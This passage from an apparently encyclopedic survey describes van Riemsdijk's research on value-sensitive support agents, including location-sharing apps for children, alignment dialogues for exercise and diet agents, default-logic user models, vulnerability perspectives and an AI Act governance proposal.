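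In *Socially adaptive electronic partners for improved support of children's values*, Kayal, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2018) compared two versions of the app. In the basic version, users sorted their contacts into family and friends and chose which groups could see their location. The adaptive version added the agreements. Thirty-four children between six and eleven, 28 of them girls, tried both versions, and half started with each. The researchers recruited them through personal connections at three day-care centres in South Holland.

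The children expected both versions to support their values, and the adaptive version to do so better. They also rated the adaptive version more highly as a tool. The researchers had predicted that it would also do better as a social actor, meaning something a user can have a relationship with, but they do not list this among their main findings.

These results are what children expected after trying an app, so they don't show whether the agreements would protect anyone's privacy or independence over months of family life. The sample was small, mostly female and not random. The adaptive version also did less than the 2015 proposal described. It carried out agreements that people had entered, but did not assess whether breaking one would serve a more important value.

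### Choosing between conflicting norms

Such agreements can contradict each other. Alice may have agreed to share her location at the park and also not to share it between three and five in the afternoon. If she is at the park at four, the app has to break one of the agreements. The original app followed the newer agreement.

Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, tested whether software could make a better choice by looking at people's values. The Dutch research programme COMMIT supported the work. Their model describes a user by a general value profile, five numbers that add up to 1 and give the relative importance of five values. Each agreement has a profile of its own, which shows how far it promotes the same values. The model predicts that the user will prefer the agreement whose profile is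 closer to the general one. With invented numbers, Alice's case might look like this:

| Profile | Friendship | Privacy | Safety | Independence | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice in general | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Share at the park | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Do not share from three to five | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The agreement about the park is much closer to Alice's general profile, so the app would share her location.

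In a study with 396 participants, value profiles significantly improved predictions of which agreement people preferred. But two simpler facts, which agreement was newer and whether it required or prohibited sharing, improved them more. All three together gave the best predictions. The original app's crude preference for the newer agreement was therefore more reasonable than one might have expected.

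The value profiles also mean more work for users, who would have to fill in a profile for every new agreement as well as the general one. The model compares agreements with the values of a single user, so when a parent and a child disagree, someone still has to decide whose profile to use.

Both studies concern location sharing in families, so they provide little evidence of how well the approach would work elsewhere. In 2019, the group published a journal article on a model of such agreements designed around users' needs.

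### Recognising social situations

A norm such as "make no sound during meetings" is useful only if the software can recognise a meeting. Kola began working on this side of the problem in 2018 with *Modelling the Social Environment*, written with Jonker and van Riemsdijk. Two years later, Kola, Jonker, Tielman and van Riemsdijk reported in the title of a workshop paper on TU Delft's list that grouping situations by their psychological characteristics gives insight into people's personal values.

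Psychological characteristics describe what a situation is like for the people in it, for example how much duty or conflict it involves. Dinner with a difficult relative and a tense staff meeting differ in place, time and company, but may have similar psychological characteristics. If groups of similar situations reveal something about a person's values, a support agent might not need to ask for a new value profile each time, as Kayal's model did. Even then, the agent would not necessarily know what the person wants on a particular evening. The researchers developed the approach further in a 2023 journal article, *Using psychological characteristics of situations for social situation comprehension in support agents*.

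## What is intimate computing, and what follows from it for AI?

Van Riemsdijk defines intimate computing as "computing with vulnerability". It covers technology as personal as a location app or a medicine reminder. *Three Perspectives on Human Vulnerability* (van Grunsven, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025), published in the *ACM Journal on Responsible Computing*, traces this definition to a 2018 text by van Riemsdijk. The article, which has van Riemsdijk among its nine authors, describes the aim as technology that helps people engage with their vulnerabilities, and reflect on them, throughout the day.

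In a profile for the University of Twente, van Riemsdijk adds two related terms. "Responsible agency" means that people can still shape their own lives when they use technology. "Interactive machine reasoning" means that a person and a machine build up knowledge together and interpret it in a back-and-forth exchange. Most of van Riemsdijk's technical work at Twente concerns that exchange.

### The digital pill

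Van Riemsdijk used the name "intimate computing" before taking the post at Twente, signing the essay *Engineers, see that we can share the right data* as assistant professor of Intimate Computing at Delft. The essay appeared in a series by the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch organisation that studies how science and technology affect society. It is undated, but it opens with two "recent" headlines about Germany's ban on children's smartwatches and the approval of the first digital pill. Both events took place in November 2017, so van Riemsdijk probably wrote the essay that winter.

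A digital pill contains a sensor that records when the patient swallows it. According to the essay, the patient's doctor receives the date and time of every dose. Patients may withdraw consent at any time, but then they share nothing.

Van Riemsdijk objects to this all-or-nothing choice because patients differ. Someone who occasionally forgets a pill only needs an alert on their own phone, but someone who constantly forgets may need a doctor or relative to know. Sharing more than necessary reduces patients' privacy and can also weaken their sense of responsibility, because somebody else is always watching and ready to step in.

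The alternative is software that lets people agree on what to share and when. A patient and her family might agree that she takes her medicine at six in the evening and that the software alerts the family if she doesn't. Van Riemsdijk asks what the software should do at 6.01 if she hasn't taken it. It could alert the family at once or wait half an hour, and the right choice depends on the situation, as it did with the virtual fence.

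Van Riemsdijk wants engineers to work on such questions with philosophers, for example in joint research teams. The essay draws on the theory of technological mediation, which holds that technology always influences what people do. On this view, nobody who uses technology acts completely autonomously, but people can still exercise freedom by being aware of how they use it. An intimate technology should support that awareness.

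The essay argues that users should decide how to share their data, and also that sharing is important for patients who constantly forget. It doesn't address cases where such a patient refuses to share.

### Asking people what they want

Software that adapts to each person has to find out what that person wants. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the software should ask them. Van Riemsdijk wrote the paper with Pei-Yu Chen, then a doctoral student at Delft; Myrthe Tielman and Catholijn Jonker, who had worked with her on the Vidi project; and Dirk Heylen, who works at Twente.

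AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that such systems learn human values by observing human behaviour. One technique for this is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function, a way of scoring outcomes, that would explain a person's observed actions.

Chen and colleagues had several objections to relying on this method for behaviour support agents, which help people act as they would like to. Behavioural data describe what someone does now, but the user of such an agent wants to change. If a man would like to take up running but spends every evening on the sofa, an agent using this method would infer that he likes being on the sofa. The philosopher Patrick Butlin had argued more generally that people act irrationally, which makes it hard to infer their values from their actions.

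The other objections concern the user's control. People find it hard to see how a system has turned a mass of data into advice, which makes it hard to correct. Chen and colleagues also cited Marijn Sax's argument that a company can use the techniques that personalise a health app to steer users towards its own ends. They hoped that an open conversation would reduce this danger, but acknowledged that conversations also arouse emotions, which can make people easier to influence.

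Their example is John, who tells an agent his ideal exercise schedule and asks for reminders. After a while he gets tired of the schedule, but the reminders continue. When he complains, the agent asks whether he has lost his motivation. He says he only wants more variety, so the agent adds swimming and makes its suggestions less regular.

Chen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of alignment:

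- between the support the agent gives and what the user needs or wants
- between the agent's user model and the user's own understanding of themselves
- between what the user does and what the user would like to do

John's reminders no longer suit him because the agent's model of him is out of date. If he had also started skipping sessions, the agent could not have told from this whether he had given up on exercise or just on that schedule. It finds out by asking him.

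An agent may have misunderstood its user from the start, or reasoned badly from correct information. Otherwise something has changed, such as the weather or the user's mood, health or goals. The proposed dialogue starts with the immediate problem, for instance by rescheduling a session. If necessary, the agent then asks about the user's values and other motives so it can update its user model and give better advice.

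### What the focus groups thought

To find out how people want such conversations to go, Chen and colleagues held two online focus groups with 13 adults, whose average age was 26. The participants read six scenarios about diet and exercise in which a fictional user and an agent were misaligned. Each scenario came with one or two scripted dialogues, and the participants discussed which parts they liked. In one scenario the agent's advice was right by accident, and in another the agent was deliberately pushy.

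The dialogues often made a bad impression. Participants said that remarks about "unhealthy food" sounded judgemental, and that an offer to make up for a treat with a "bland diet" sounded like punishment. One said that being asked whether health mattered more than comfort "just gives me guilt". Questions about values, which were supposed to be the main advantage of talking, confused or annoyed people when they came up suddenly.

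The researchers concluded that an agent should show empathy when someone departs from a plan, offer alternatives, and give factual reasons for its advice. It should also choose its words carefully and stop at the right time. But participants' preferences differed. One wanted the agent to ask about exercise even on tiring days, while another wanted it to move the session without asking. A third suggested letting users choose between a tough trainer and an empathetic one.

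The study, with thirteen young adults, was too small to show how common these reactions are, and the participants were reacting to someone else's conversation with an agent. But it does reveal a difficulty for the proposal, because participants least enjoyed being asked about the information that is hardest to get from behaviour.

### Misreporting, fatigue and harmful wishes

People can be wrong about themselves or lie. Chen and colleagues replied to this objection that an agent can never fully know how its users see themselves, so it has to rely on what they say. They called users the "ultimate source" of information about their needs. The agent can still respond to behaviour, for example by starting a conversation when a user skips a session.

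This reply is incomplete, because if irrationality makes behaviour an unreliable guide to values, it can make self-reports unreliable too. The focus groups suggest another reason to doubt them, since someone who feels judged has a motive to give a flattering answer. An agent that compared what people say with what they do could at least notice a discrepancy, but it would still need the user's help to explain it.

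Users may also tire of talking. Participants frequently asked, "Why doesn't the system just learn from my behaviours automatically?" In response, Chen and colleagues conjectured that there is a trade-off between privacy, effort and correctness. An agent needs information to give good support, which it can get by tracking people or questioning them. They thought it would be "difficult if not impossible" to get the support right without doing either. They left open how to find the best balance for a particular user.

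A later paper, *Why don't you do what you said you would?* (Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2025), studied ways of asking people why they had not kept to a plan. *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that van Riemsdijk co-supervised, reports that open questions made people feel they had answered more completely, but took more mental effort and made the conversation less pleasant. Multiple-choice questions were easier to use but could limit the depth and variety of the answers. An agent could perhaps use multiple choice for everyday problems and open questions when none of the options fits.

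The hardest case is a user who wants something harmful. Someone with an eating disorder might ask for help with a dangerous diet, and might describe the goal quite accurately. The 2023 paper offers little help here, because it explicitly sets aside what would be morally right for the user to do. It also leaves open whether an agent should follow what a person wants now or what the person needs in the long term, and deals instead with how to talk about such conflicts.

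They restricted themselves to individual values as well, so they didn't have to settle whose values an AI system should follow when people disagree. But this leaves out the relatives and others whose norms the socially adaptive partner of 2015 was meant to respect. An alignment dialogue has only one user, so a relative who would suffer from that user's wishes has no part in it.

### User models that people can correct

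A conversation is useful only if the agent can change its reasoning as a result. For this purpose, van Riemsdijk returned to default logic, which the thesis had used to keep an agent's conflicting goals apart. The new work began with *Using Non-Monotonic Reasoning for Understandable and Flexible User-Models* at a workshop in 2023. In non-monotonic reasoning, new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. In 2024 Johanna Wolff of Twente, Victor de Boer of VU Amsterdam, Heylen and van Riemsdijk applied default logic to agents whose users' circumstances and wishes change, in *Using Default Logic to Create Adaptable User Models for Behavior Support Agents*.

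In Pisa in June 2025, the same four presented a way to correct such an agent. *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*, by Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, starts with a user who rejects a suggestion by saying, "I don't want to go running because it is raining". This could mean that the agent has not detected the rain, that the user would rather avoid running in the rain, or that running in the rain is out of the question. Each meaning requires a different correction.

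The agent has a knowledge base K of things it treats as certain, and a set D of default rules for making assumptions. Suppose K contains the facts that it is dry and that the user wants only one workout a day. D contains two rules:

- dry : run / run
- ⊤ : row / row

The agent may assume a run if it is dry and nothing contradicts running, and it may assume a session on the rowing machine if nothing contradicts rowing. It can't assume both, because the user wants only one workout, so the rules give two extensions, one with running and one with rowing. The agent picks the one the user prefers, here running. In a full program, it makes such choices first about the user's circumstances, then about goals and finally about actions.

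When the user objects, the agent states the goal, the action and the circumstances behind its advice, and the user points to the part that is wrong. The agent then looks for the cause. With some invented objections, the procedure works like this:

| The user's objection | What the agent finds | How they resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't dry. | "Dry" is in the knowledge base. | The user removes it. |
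| I would rather row. | Rowing was possible but ranked lower. | The user changes the ranking. |
| I would rather swim. | No rule leads to swimming. | The user explains when to suggest swimming and how to rank it. |
| I want to run, although it is wet. | The rule for running requires dry weather. | The user adds "dry" as a fact, or asks whether the agent could assume it. |
| I want to run, although my knee hurts. | Other information rules out running. | The agent shows that information, and the user looks for the mistake in it. |

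The agent can give a reason for each step because it has a formal proof of its conclusion. Wolff and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people scrutinise the agent, not to persuade them that it was right. This fits van Riemsdijk's idea of responsible agency.

In the fourth case, someone who enjoys running in the rain wants to change the rule, but the procedure only lets users change the facts, so the user would have to tell the agent that it is dry. The agent also does not yet distinguish a permanent change from an exception for one day. Users can ask "why not rowing?" but not "what if it rained?", because the agent would have to work out its advice again for each such question.

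Wolff and colleagues had not yet tried the procedure with users. They also thought users should not be able to change everything, since some changes could make the agent unsafe. Such limits begin to address the problem of harmful wishes, but they left for later work the questions of which knowledge to protect and how to get users to accept the limits.

The prototype in Chen's dissertation, defended at Delft on 9 March 2026, takes a different technical approach. It extracts information from a user's answers and stores it in a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "John – enjoys – swimming". A second graph contains medical and behavioural knowledge. The prototype uses both graphs to choose its advice. If exercise would do someone good, it can suggest a gym visit or a walk with friends, depending on that person's schedule and motives. The medical graph gives it a basis for advice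 other than the user's wishes, but somebody still has to decide what it should do when the two conflict.

Chen also asked medical experts whether such conversations could help health-care professionals. The experts thought the agents could prepare patients for appointments, make sensitive subjects easier to discuss and help with early diagnosis. An experiment then compared ways of presenting the conversations to professionals. Full transcripts preserved nuance but took longer to read than summaries, which risked oversimplifying. This use raises the concern of the Rathenau essay again, because a patient who confides in an agent may not want the doctor to see everything.

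### Three perspectives on vulnerability

In 2025, van Riemsdijk put the essay's call for collaboration into practice by publishing two papers with philosophers. In the paper on vulnerability, van Grunsven and colleagues argue that engineers need individualist, relationalist and enactivist perspectives. They draw on several philosophical traditions and on critical disability studies, a field that examines how society contributes to disability.

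The digital pill illustrates the difference. An individualist traces vulnerability to something in the patient, such as an illness or a poor memory, and might conclude that the patient needs a reminder. A relationalist looks at the patient's dependence on other people and at what those people can do. On this view, a pill that reports every dose may protect the patient from forgetting but expose them to pressure from a doctor or relative.

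Enactivism is the view that living beings make sense of the world by acting in it with their bodies. An enactivist designer would ask how the pill changes the patient's experience of taking medicine. A patient who relied on a breakfast routine and on noticing how they felt might stop paying attention to either once a sensor keeps the record.

Van Grunsven and colleagues argue that using all three perspectives reduces the risk that a device meant to relieve one vulnerability will worsen it or create another. They do not claim to have a finished design method. They call for more work on how to use the perspectives when designing with future users, and on who in a design team should be responsible for making sure the team considers all three.

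### Social disruption and the AI Act

The other joint paper, *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance* (Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues, 2025), looks at society rather than individual devices. It discusses the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Van Riemsdijk is the only one of its eight authors from a computing group. The others work in philosophy, ethics or related fields, and the Twente philosopher Anna Puzio, who is one of them, also co-wrote the paper on vulnerability.

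The AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The paper identifies four categories in the law: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The law bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk, such as emotion recognition at work, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems.

Marchiori and colleagues support this approach but think it misses what philosophers of technology call soft impacts, which are changes in norms, values, habits and concepts. Smartphones, for example, changed how available people expect each other to be online. Hard impacts, such as pollution or injury, are fairly easy to measure and trace to a cause. A soft impact may be neither clearly harmful nor clearly good, so a law against harm does not readily apply to it.

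They therefore propose assessing how socially disruptive a technology is as well as how risky. The assessment would cover how deeply the technology affects beliefs and institutions, how many areas of society it reaches, what feelings it provokes and how serious the moral questions are. It would also cover how uncertain the effects are, how fast they arrive, how hard they are to reverse and how unequally they fall on different groups. Disruption can be good or bad in this account, so a high score might call for public debate, new institutions or rethinking norms in cases where a ban would make no sense.

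The authors illustrate the method with speculative scores for three uses of AI. Social scoring, which the Act prohibits, scores as more disruptive than recruitment, which the Act treats as high-risk. Assessment in higher education scores moderately on several dimensions, and the authors say it deserves attention although the Act sets no binding rules for it. That example is a mistake, because Annex III lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. The scores for social scoring also add up to nine dimensions instead of eight.

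These slips do not refute the general argument, but the method is far from usable. Marchiori and colleagues do not say how to weight the dimensions, and they accept that a real assessment would need careful empirical work. For now, their list is most useful as a set of questions to ask about systems that seem harmless under the law. For example, a support agent that millions of people consult about their habits could change what they expect of themselves and their families even if it never injured anyone.

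Neither this paper nor van Riemsdijk's university profile states a position on catastrophic AI risk or slowing AI development, although the paper says that society should avoid some rare and extreme disruptions.
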